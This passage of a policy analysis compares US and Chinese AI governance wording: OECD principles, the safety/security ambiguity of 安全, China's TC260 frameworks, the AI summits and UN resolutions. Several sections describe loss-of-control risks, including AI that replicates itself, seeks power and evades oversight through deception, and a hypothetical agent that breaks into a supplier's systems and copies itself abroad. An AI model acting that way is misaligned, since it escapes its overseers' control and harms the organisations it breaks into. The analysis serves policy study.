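| Five principles | Governments should "promote and implement" them | Wording kept; the G20 "supports" them |
| Five recommendations on national policy and cooperation | Governments should implement them | Wording kept; the G20 only "takes note" of them |
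| Preamble | Cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and AI's implications for democracy | Dropped |
| Definitions | Five terms, including "AI actors" | Dropped |
| Monitoring | A committee reports within five years, then regularly | Dropped |
| Legal force | Not binding, but governments should do their utmost | "Non-binding" |

China therefore accepted the words "democratic values" in a negotiated text. This was a real concession, since it could have held out for their removal, but a small one. The duty to respect these values falls on "AI actors", and without the OECD's definition of that term, a government can take it to mean companies and not its own police. The list of values omits elections, and nobody checks compliance. In their G20 (2019) statement, the ministers described the annex as offering "guidance for consideration by policy makers". A year later, under Saudi Arabia's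 presidency, they supported the recommendations as well as the principles, but each promised to advance them "in accordance with national priorities", according to Eye of Riyadh.

The first Trump White House overstated the result when it wrote that the G20 had "adopted these principles". Kratsios's remark that China was failing to meet the standards of the Global Partnership is a better argument, because endorsing a principle is different from following it. The Chinese ministry's own text four years later suggests that Beijing had tolerated the 2019 wording without preferring it. The text kept "democracy" as one of six common values, referred twice to "rights and interests", and never mentioned "human rights". The OECD has moved the other way and now titles its principle "Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy", according to its overview.

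### Selective partners

American governments did not apply the democratic test consistently. Biden invited about 110 governments to his first Summit for Democracy, including Angola, Iraq and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The American organisation Freedom House rated all three "not free". He left out Hungary and Turkey, though both had adhered to the OECD principles, and Singapore, a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI.

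Chip exports show the pattern more clearly. Under Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, the 18 places with the freest access were all democracies, but other democracies, including India, Brazil and Poland, were in the same middle tier as the monarchies of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump then dropped the rule and announced large AI deals with Gulf states, which CNAS (2025) saw as the start of a shift from restricting American AI to promoting it abroad.

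Defenders of American policy can argue that selling chips is a security decision. The seller needs to know whether the buyer will keep the chips from an adversary, and a well-run monarchy may do that better than a chaotic democracy. Refusing to sell to the Gulf states might also have sent them to Huawei. These are good reasons to judge buyers by their trustworthiness, but they undercut any suggestion that values decide who gets the technology.

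The Trump administration has partly escaped the charge of drawing ideological lines by lowering the standard for partners. Its plan offers American technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", whatever their political system. This is more candid than the Biden-era language, but it is hard to reconcile with countering "authoritarian influence" when some of the best customers are authoritarian. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* observes that the plan treats partners largely as potential customers or as obstacles to bring into line.

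### Human rights in the Chinese version

Human rights advocates have the opposite complaint about China. They argue that if any question about a political system counts as drawing an ideological line, nobody can ask whether a government uses AI to identify protesters or monitor a minority. People most need protection in those cases, and often only outsiders can raise them safely.

Chinese diplomats can point to the Initiative's clauses on privacy and discrimination, and to its request that states respect "relevant international laws", which include human rights treaties. They can also argue that China considers subsistence and development the most basic human rights, and that a village without a clinic may benefit more from a diagnostic model than from a declaration. These arguments show that the Chinese position has moral content, but they don't answer the objection. China signed the International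 Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has not ratified it, so "relevant" leaves out much of the law that would protect a dissident.

Washington's complaint would carry more weight if its own texts still addressed human rights. The diplomatic part of its 2025 Action Plan doesn't contain the words "human rights" either. An activist challenging facial recognition in either country would find more to quote in the principles both governments endorsed in 2019.

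## Safety, security and human control

American and Chinese officials both say they want safe AI. But the Chinese word for safety, *anquan* (安全), also means security, so the two governments can agree on a sentence about "AI safety" while having different dangers in mind.

In English, safety means protection from accidents or malfunctions, and security means protection from adversaries. If a hospital's diagnostic program misreads a scan because of a malfunction, that is a safety problem, but if a hacker causes the error, it is a security problem. English is one of the few languages that separate the two, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025).

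Some dangers fit neither "safety" nor "security" well. One is loss of control, the usual term for an AI system evading its operators' instructions. No outside enemy is behind it, but the system isn't behaving like a broken part either. The remedy officials name is human control, the principle that people make consequential decisions or can override those made by AI systems.

### One Chinese word, two English ones

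The Shanghai Declaration of July 2024 contains this sentence:

> 我们高度重视人工智能的安全问题，特别是数据安全与隐私保护。

UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025) reproduces the official English version alongside the Chinese: "We attach great importance to AI safety, especially to data security and privacy protection." The Chinese sentence uses 安全 for both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese reader sees data security and privacy protection as the most important part of a single subject. Because the English uses two different words, its readers may take "AI safety" as a promise about malfunctioning AI. The word "especially" suggests that the sentence is mainly about security, since data and privacy mostly need protecting from people who steal or misuse information.

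The translators made different choices elsewhere:

| Chinese | Where it appears | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性 | Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable" |
| 安全性、可靠性、可控性和公平性 | Shanghai Declaration, 2024, opening | "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness" |
| 安全性与可靠性 | Shanghai Declaration, 2024, on hacking | "security and reliability" |
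| 发展、安全与治理 | Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023, on a UN institution | "development, security, and governance" |

In English, China called for "secure" AI in October 2023 and "safe" AI in July 2024, but the Chinese word was the same both times. The change may reflect the "AI safety" summits that foreign governments were holding by then, or a different translator may have chosen the word.

Translation from English into Chinese can also blur the distinction between safety and security. The Chinese title of the American-sponsored UN resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI translates "safe" as 安全, which covers both safety and security, and "secure" as 可靠, which means "reliable".

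Chinese writers can distinguish safety from security when they need to. Engineers write 功能安全 for functional safety and 网络安全 for cybersecurity. Diplomatic texts usually use 安全 without a qualifier, so readers have to infer the meaning from context.

The clearest example of how broadly "safety" can be used is the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from TC260, a Chinese cybersecurity standards committee that works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Its "safety risks" include biased data, hallucinations and adversarial attacks, which a Western engineer would expect, but also threats to "ideological security". Under "inherent safety risks", it lists the danger that certain countries will use export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips, so by this usage American chip controls are an AI safety problem.

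Critics see this breadth as a cover for political control. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the state's idea of AI safety and security are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". The criticism is fair where safety rules serve censorship, but the English word "safety" is also used broadly. American writers on AI safety have often included bias and misinformation, and the Trump administration made much the same complaint about the word.

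### "Equal emphasis on development and security"

In the 2023 Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" and asks all countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security" (发展和安全并重).

The adjectives "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" come from the Global Security Initiative, a set of principles on international security that Xi Jinping announced in April 2022. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs traces them to a 2014 speech by Xi and explains that common security means "respecting and safeguarding the security of every country". AI governance is one of twenty priorities in the Chinese government's *Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023). The last priority is to promote "sustainable security through sustainable development", which includes keeping supply chains stable. China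 had already called for "equal emphasis" on development and security in its 2020 Global Initiative on Data Security, so its wording on AI combines a phrase from data policy with Xi's theory of security.

China argues, roughly, that poverty and backwardness breed conflict, so a country that can't develop won't stay secure. It also argues that development needs limits because uncontrolled development brings accidents, crime and unrest, and that no state should make itself secure by weakening another. The Fudan Development Institute's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* applies this argument domestically, warning that risks could get out of control if innovation outpaces governance, while bad governance could stifle innovation.

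Few American officials would object to that last sentence. They would find common security harder to accept, because US chip controls are meant to make the country more secure by limiting what a rival can do. If a US official accepted the full formula, Beijing could cite it against the United States in the next dispute over Nvidia.

The formula offers no help when development and security conflict. One of TC260's principles is to "prioritize the innovative development of AI", and the next is to treat preventing risks as "the starting point and ultimate goal", but development and risk prevention can't both come first. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), by two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that China currently gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

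### Loss of control in China's framework

TC260 published version 1.0 of its framework on 9 September 2024 to implement the 2023 Initiative. The last ethical risk it lists is that AI may become "uncontrollable in the future". TC260 describes systems that acquire outside resources, replicate themselves, become self-aware, seek power and try to "seize control from humans". This is striking for a body that answers to an internet censor, because it is close to what the most worried Western researchers describe.

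The proposed remedies are much more modest. In the framework's closing table, which matches risks to countermeasures, TC260 lists only one measure against the danger of uncontrollable AI, "emergency management and control" for AI in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive sectors. This would help if an AI system at a power company misbehaved but would do little about a model that had already copied itself elsewhere. In separate guidelines, TC260 tells users in these sectors to keep AI "under human authorization" and subject to human control, to avoid relying on it completely for decisions, and to be able to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident.

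Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), a note from a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports three main changes:

- a new category for the wider effects of AI on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and energy use
- five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious", which depend on how a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed
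- guidelines for each stage of a system's life instead of for each kind of user

The framework's drafters also wrote more urgently about loss of control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state-owned China Daily, reports that they now thought they could not rule out sudden "leaps" in intelligence that would create a risk of AI "vying with humanity for control". An appendix on trustworthy AI calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that people make the final decision. Sheehan and Singer report that the drafters suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

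Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework improves on the 2024 version, but Chinese companies don't have to follow it. The Cyberspace Administration described it as a "technical document", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Sheehan and Singer think the Chinese system is likely to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the American one would, and some rules on labelling AI-generated content had already followed from version 1.0. They add that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far.

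They also think the framework is mainly for Chinese readers, since its drafters released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. This makes it better evidence of what Chinese experts fear than a speech to foreign diplomats would be. It also includes a grading system for China's own ministries, which the government would hardly need if it only wanted to look responsible abroad.

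### American safety language from 2023 to 2026

President Biden's officials treated AI safety risks as shared between countries. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. It identified such models partly by three dangers: making weapons of mass destruction easier for non-experts to build, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

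Less than a year after Biden's order, TC260 used very similar language. It warned that AI could help non-experts "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the same four verbs that appear in the order. Its description of AI-made cyberweapons follows Biden's just as closely, and the Chinese drafters had very probably read the order. Whatever the two governments said to each other in public, their technical staff were worried about many of the same things.

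In 2025 the Trump administration turned against the word "safety". Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that February that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He said that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name and complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

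If "safety" covers both nerve agents and offensive jokes, a regulator with a mandate to deal with nerve agents also gains power over jokes. Vance told the summit that not all safety concerns would "go out the window".

The administration kept security as a priority, as the chip controls and model tests in its AI Action Plan show. The plan also called for research on how to control AI systems and understand their inner workings, but it treated gaps in control and understanding as an engineering problem that slows adoption, not as a reason for rules. Harms that involve no adversary lost the most attention, because a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, or an American company's model that escapes its operators' control, is hard to describe as a threat from China.

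By late 2026 some of the older language had come back. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a new dialogue with China would help guard against shared risks, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". They had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Trump had accepted the alert system in September but was then reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

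Bessent said the dialogue was meant to manage shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He may well have had the year's accidents with AI agents in mind, but he did not name any in the remarks that Reuters reported.

Bessent and Trump don't strictly contradict each other. Two governments can compare testing methods without requiring anyone to test, and can warn each other of incidents without passing a law to prevent them. This is probably the administration's best position, because it reduces the danger of a crisis without giving China any say over American companies. Its weakness is that, without a rule, the company that built a model decides whether to hold it back when a test goes badly.

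Some American legislators have gone further than the administration. The phrase "loss of control" appears in California's Senate Bill 53 and in the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook*. Apollo, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, adds that policymakers still lack a shared, usable understanding of the phrase.

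### Human control in three cases

China has long been willing to promise human control in general terms. In July 2023, its ambassador told the Security Council that countries must ensure "that risks beyond human control do not occur" and that mankind can "press the stop button at critical moments" (Zhang 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). Three months later, the Initiative called for AI to "always" remain under human control (始终处于人类控制之下). American officials have preferred the terms "human judgment", "oversight" or "human in the loop".

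Any of these phrases can mean very little. A person who approves everything a machine proposes has authority but no real control. Control also requires enough independent information to disagree with the machine and enough time to act on the disagreement.

Nuclear weapons are the case in which the United States and China have jointly used the phrase "human control". In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain it over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The promise required little of either side, since no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war on his behalf. China's 2023 security paper had already endorsed the principle that a nuclear war "must never be fought".

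The wording Biden and Xi shared in November 2024 calls for human control over the "decision" to use nuclear weapons, which leaves out the systems that tell a leader whether an attack is under way. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles in flight. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five and correctly reported a false alarm. If AI filters the satellite data, the radar data and the intelligence summary, a president may have the authority to refuse a launch but no independent evidence on which to base that choice. A rule the Biden administration issued for American agencies in October 2024 was broader and covered part of this gap. It barred them from using AI to remove people from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear weapons.

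Suppose an army launches a drone programmed to find and destroy air-defence radars in a certain area. Two hours later, the drone selects a radar and attacks it. The operator chose the area and the type of target but not that particular radar, and could not see that an ambulance was parked next to it.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment before launch, so a drone could comply without supervision afterward. American officials defend the flexible wording by arguing that a ship's defensive gun has only seconds to stop a missile and can't wait for approval of each shot. They have resisted "human control" as a legal standard because it suggests that someone must supervise the weapon throughout.

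Zhang used much stronger language in 2023. He wanted the world to ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur", which would seem to rule out the drone. But in 2018, when Chinese diplomats defined the autonomous weapons they would ban, they included only those that, among other things, kill indiscriminately and cannot be stopped once started. Few armies would want such weapons, and China's proposed ban would probably allow the drone too. In 2019 both governments accepted a principle of human *responsibility* for decisions on the use of weapons, which establishes who is accountable but not how much the operator must know or do.

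An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps that it chooses itself. An electricity company might give an agent the passwords it needs to find and repair faults in the company's network. The agent could then decide that a fault lies with a supplier, get into the supplier's computers and shut down an important system.

Under TC260's guidelines, the company should have kept the agent under human authorization. But an agent may take thousands of steps in an hour, so in practice people authorize the goal and a set of permissions. The "one-click control" of version 2.0 is more useful, provided the agent is still running on machines the company controls. If the agent has copied itself to a server in another country, the control no longer works on it, and the authorities there may not know it exists. Bessent's phrase about human judgment was broad enough to cover such an agent,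 but it had no qualifiers. Xi's request to Trump in Shenzhen, which used the words of the 2023 Initiative, was equally general.

The principle also doesn't cover the aims of the people in control. If an intelligence service orders an agent to disable a foreign hospital's network, and the agent does exactly that and stops when told, it has remained fully under human control. Sheehan and Singer point out that in China, AI that escapes human control would also escape the Communist Party's control. A dissident may be in more immediate danger from AI the Party controls than from AI that escapes it.

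If an AI agent escaped human control, an alert channel between the United States and China could be more useful than a promise to keep AI under control. A government that found a foreign agent in its power grid would first want to know whether anyone had sent it. An early call from the other government saying that nobody had could prevent retaliation, if the call was believed.

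## How the AI summits moved from "safety" to "action" and "impact"

Governments have held four general summits on AI since November 2023, and the vocabulary has changed each time. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit. South Korea added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, and France held an AI Action Summit. In February 2026 India held an AI Impact Summit, whose declaration doesn't contain the word "safety". China signed texts at every summit except Seoul, and the United States did so at every summit except Paris, where it refused to sign.

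| Summit | Host's stated purpose | Outcome text and signatories | Key nouns | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, 1–2 Nov 2023 | Consider the risks of the most advanced AI and reduce them together | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU | Safety, risk | Signed | Signed |
| AI Seoul Summit, 21–22 May 2024 | Build on Bletchley, adding innovation and inclusivity | Seoul Declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministerial Statement: 27 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Signed both | Signed neither |
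| AI Action Summit, Paris, 10–11 Feb 2025 | Advance the public interest and narrow digital divides | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | Public interest, capacity-building, sustainability | Refused | Signed |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 16–20 Feb 2026 | Share AI's benefits with all humanity | New Delhi Declaration: 91 countries and organisations by 24 Feb 2026 | Access, adoption, skills | Endorsed | Endorsed |

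### Bletchley Park: a safety text that China could sign

Britain had narrow aims. It wanted governments to consider the risks of AI, "especially at the frontier of development", and discuss how to reduce them together, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). "Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose models. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the signatories agreed that these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether on purpose or by accident, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

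The United States signed easily, because President Biden had issued an executive order on many of the same dangers two days earlier. China's signature is more surprising. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had invited China over objections from members of his party. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, told the opening session that countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI" whatever their size, Reuters reported. His delegation promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced two weeks before. The delegation also asked for more representation of developing countries and equal weight for development and security, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023).

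The Bletchley text accommodated much of China's position. Governments could classify risks "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which left China free to define safety in its own way. They welcomed help for developing countries to build AI capacity and close the "development gap". They encouraged companies to be open about their plans for dangerous models, but gave no foreign government a right to check. The text doesn't mention democratic values. In return, China accepted repeated references to human rights, a phrase that its own Initiative does not use.

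Signing the declaration also gave Beijing a chance to present its framing to a British audience. Ten days later, the Chinese ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, described the Initiative in The Times. His article, which appears in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article* (2023), repeats the Initiative's objection to "ideological lines" and "exclusive groups" but leaves out its sharper complaint about technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures.

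Britain's welcome to China had limits. The Japan Times (2023) reported that China said Wu had attended the ministerial meeting on the second day, but that Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants and China did not appear in the group photograph. That day, ten countries and the EU, but not China, backed a plan for governments to help test new models before release.

### Seoul: two texts without China

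South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. Britain wanted to build on the Bletchley Declaration and discuss how to share AI's benefits more equally, according to the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*. The South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, spoke of expanding the discussion to innovation and inclusivity. Some critics thought the extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive, and CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* found some merit in the criticism.

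CSIS also reports that the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting. China therefore had no opportunity to accept or reject the leaders' text. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the same ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing plan at Bletchley called for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values" and supported the G7's code of conduct for AI companies. China would have found it hard to sign a text containing either passage.

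China's absence from the ministers' statement the following day is harder to explain. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) officially lists China as a participant, but MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* noted that the agreement did not include it. The statement, published in full in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), doesn't mention democratic values, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both signed it. The ministers were worried about models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves.

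These dangers probably did not deter China, because a Chinese standards committee described very similar ones four months later. The practical steps may have been more of a problem. The ministers promised to promote "credible external evaluations" of frontier models and planned to share testing methods through AI safety institutes. China had no such institute, and it could have seen outside evaluation of Chinese models as an opening for foreign inspection. This is only an inference, since the hosts' documents do not explain China's absence. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, did sign voluntary safety commitments in Seoul, alongside OpenAI, Google and others.

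The ministers also agreed to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe without measures to reduce them, and aimed to have proposals ready for the summit in France. This was the most specific safety plan in any of the main texts of the four summits.

### Paris: Beijing signs and Washington refuses

The Paris statement doesn't mention those thresholds. France had already moved safety down the agenda in 2024, when its officials told CSIS that safety would be one of only five topics. President Macron had an interest in the other topics, particularly investment. On the eve of the summit, he announced 109 billion euros of planned AI investment in France.

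The statement commits its signatories to making AI "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe" and trustworthy. It aims to advance the public interest and narrow digital divides, according to the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada. The signatories also promised to avoid market concentration, make AI sustainable, and start the UN's dialogue and scientific panel on AI. They credited the Bletchley and Seoul summits with progress on safety but added little to it.

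Vice President Vance spoke on the second day. His subject was "AI opportunity", he said, and not the safety theme that had given the Bletchley summit its name, according to Shivaram (2025), in *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*. He made four main points:

- American AI would remain the world's gold standard, and the United States wanted to be other countries' partner of choice.
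- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI had to stay "free from ideological bias", and American AI would not become a tool of "authoritarian censorship", as Deseret News (2025) quoted him.
- AI should make workers more productive and not replace them.

Vance aimed much of the speech at his European hosts, whose rules on online content and personal data he described as a burden on American companies. He also said that "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI to "rewrite history, surveil users, and censor speech", according to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He did not name China, but his warning about cheap, subsidised cameras and 5G equipment from authoritarian countries left little doubt about which country he meant.

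China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as Xi's special representative. Speaking the day before Vance, he said China was willing to work with others to "promote development, safeguard security" and share AI's achievements, according to China's State Council (2025). CGTN (2025) reported that he called for cooperation on innovation, benefits for everyone and better global governance, and invited all parties to that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. He kept to the three headings of the 2023 Initiative (development, security and governance), and neither report of his speech includes a complaint about the United States.

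ThePrint reported that the United States and Britain had refused to sign the statement. Vance did not discuss it in his speech, so the American reasons have to be inferred from the administration's other actions. Any one of three possible reasons could have been enough. The statement's title included the word "inclusive", and three weeks earlier Trump had ordered federal agencies to end their diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. The statement also called for AI that is sustainable for "the planet", and Trump had ordered withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. The UN dialogue and panel were the kind of bodies that Kratsios would attack at the Security Council that September.

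A government should not sign a text it doesn't intend to carry out, and by that standard the US refusal was more honest than a signature would have been. Britain had different objections. A government spokesperson said it agreed with much of the text, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address the harder questions about national security. A government could therefore refuse to sign the Paris statement and still want more attention to the dangers of AI.

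Beijing already supported many of the points that Washington probably disliked. The signatories endorsed a central role for the UN, help for developing countries and open models, all of which appear in China's own documents. China again had to accept human rights language, but the statement created no body to check compliance. China also gained some favourable publicity. Chinese state media contrasted China's signature with the absence of an American one, and analysts quoted by China Daily (2025) said that this made Xi's 2023 Initiative more relevant. That account is partisan, but the United States had in fact chosen not to sign.

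### New Delhi: a text that asked very little

A year later both governments endorsed the same declaration. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers, including China and the United States. Costa Rica and Guatemala joined soon afterwards, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

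The declaration covers seven subjects, including access to AI resources, skills, science and energy efficiency. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, and the endorsers "take note of" seven things, including a charter, a research network and two playbooks. "Take note of" is one of the weakest verbs in diplomacy because it acknowledges that something exists without expressing a view of it. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that there were no concrete commitments.

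The declaration was easier for the United States to sign because it does not mention the UN, human rights, market concentration or sustainability. Its section on energy refers instead to efficiency and resilience. The endorsers recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policies that "enable innovation", which is close to what Vance had asked for in Paris. They also promise to respect national sovereignty. Kratsios could therefore reject global governance in New Delhi without contradicting his government's endorsement of the summit's text.

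China also wanted respect for sovereignty, and it got support for open-source AI and for "enabling all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI". That phrase is close to China's claim of equal rights, but it includes no right to AI and no objection to export controls. American officials could read it as support for selling American AI abroad.

The declaration also departs slightly from the American-sponsored UN resolution of 2024, replacing "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI with "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. American officials who disliked the word "safety" would have noticed the omission of "safe". Beijing lost little, because the Chinese word 安全 covers both "safe" and "secure". The word "democratic" appears only in the name of a charter on the "Democratic Diffusion of AI", where it refers to broad access.

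This caution made the text widely acceptable. Iran and Israel both endorsed it, as did Russia and Ukraine. Its defenders could say that the summit at least kept all these governments in one process, and that a shared library of AI tools may be more useful to a poor country than another set of principles. But the fact that 91 very different endorsers accepted such a cautious text within days is not much evidence that they agree about AI.

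Most of the wording was fixed before the New Delhi summit began. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft, sent to EU delegations on 10 February, that is almost identical to the final version. Any American or Chinese objections therefore had to come before the summit, in exchanges that the governments have not published.

### Five words in four texts

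A rough way to measure the change is to count how often five words occur in each summit's main text, which for Seoul is the leaders' declaration.

| Word | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safety | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| risk or risks | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| inclusive | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| development | 5 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| innovation | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

These are hand counts of the English texts, excluding titles, headings and lists of signatories. They include compounds such as "risk-based", names such as "Sustainable Development Goals" and one "developmental" in the New Delhi text, but not related words such as "safe", "inclusivity" or "developing". The Paris counts use the Canadian copy. Other copies abbreviate "Sustainable Development Goals" and so have one fewer "development".

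Adjusted for length, "safety" is about as frequent in the Seoul Declaration as in the much longer Bletchley Declaration. "Risk" was already much rarer in Seoul, but "safety" became less frequent only later, in Paris and New Delhi.

Counts of the word "development" are misleading because it can mean economic progress or simply the making of something. Four of the five uses in the Bletchley text are about the progress of countries, as in "development gap". The New Delhi text, from a summit held in a developing country, uses the word most often, but only two of its eleven uses are clearly about that. The others refer to training workers, scientific research, building AI or setting up the summit's own projects.

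Word counts also don't measure commitment. Ministers at the Seoul summit planned to define thresholds for dangerous models, which would have mattered more than a dozen uses of the word "safety", but they did not carry out the plan.

### The institutes drop the word

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes at Bletchley, and leaders agreed in Seoul to link such institutes in a network. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

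Three AI safety bodies dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the international network of institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

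The British and American institutes still test advanced models under their new names. Britain's choice of "security" fits its complaint that the Paris statement had neglected national security. But a new name can change what an institute's staff feel free to study, and a body devoted to security can more easily neglect harms that no enemy causes.

China adopted the word "safety" as other countries were dropping it. In Paris, a group of Chinese universities and research institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders presented as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. The association's Chinese name puts development first (发展与安全), and 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security".

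### Why the vocabulary changed

The hosts' interests explain much of the early change, since each wanted something different from its summit. Safety was mainly a British priority. South Korea added innovation and inclusivity in May 2024. By then, about six months before Trump won the American election, France had already chosen the title "AI Action Summit" and planned to make safety one topic of five. India wanted investment, and *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported a $200 billion boost. India also hoped to become a counterweight to the United States and China, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

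But a host that wants to talk about investment can still mention safety, as France did. India did not object to the word, and had announced its own AI safety institute in January 2025. The change of government in Washington better explains why the word disappeared altogether. After Paris, any host that wanted an American signature knew roughly what to avoid, and "inclusive", "sustainable", "safety" and the UN are missing from the New Delhi text. The evidence is circumstantial, because the drafts that might show who removed what are not public.

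A third possible explanation is pressure from developing countries. Three African countries signed at Bletchley, none signed the Seoul Declaration, and twelve are on the Indian embassy's list. Poorer governments have been asking for access, affordability and skills, and China had supported them on this since Bletchley. This pressure helps explain the subjects that New Delhi took up, but not why they displaced safety, since several of the same governments also want protection from AI. Somalia and Sierra Leone, for example, asked the UN Security Council for common standards or rules five months before the New Delhi summit.

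On this evidence, safety would have lost its central place even if Trump had lost the election, because the French had already shifted the focus away from it, though it probably would not have vanished from the text.

Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The Swiss will have a reason to bring safety back, after a year in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers and Washington agreed to discuss testing and incident alerts with Beijing. But Geneva houses the UN's European headquarters, and Trump promises to oppose "globalist" regulation. If the Swiss propose a text that mentions safety but creates no new rules, Washington's response will help show whether it objects to the word or to the regulation it associates with the word.

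## What both governments accepted or refused at the UN, in APEC and on military AI

The hosts of the four AI summits chose the guests as well as the subject, so a government may have signed or refused because of the other participants as much as the wording. The UN General Assembly allows a fairer comparison. In 2024 its 193 members adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, about three months apart. American diplomats led the work on resolution 78/265, and Chinese diplomats led 78/311.

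### Two General Assembly resolutions

| | 78/265, led by the United States (21 March 2024) | 78/311, led by China (1 July 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development" | "Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence" |
| Human rights | States should stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law | Trustworthy AI respects human rights, but the stress is on access |
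| Development | AI should speed up progress on the UN's development goals, and richer countries should help close digital divides | Helping developing countries to build AI capacity is the main subject |
| Business environment | Not a theme of its own | Should be fair, open, inclusive and "non-discriminatory" |
| Role of the UN | It "uniquely contributes" to a global consensus | It has a central part in cooperation on capacity building |
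| Co-sponsors | More than 120, including China | More than 140, including the United States |

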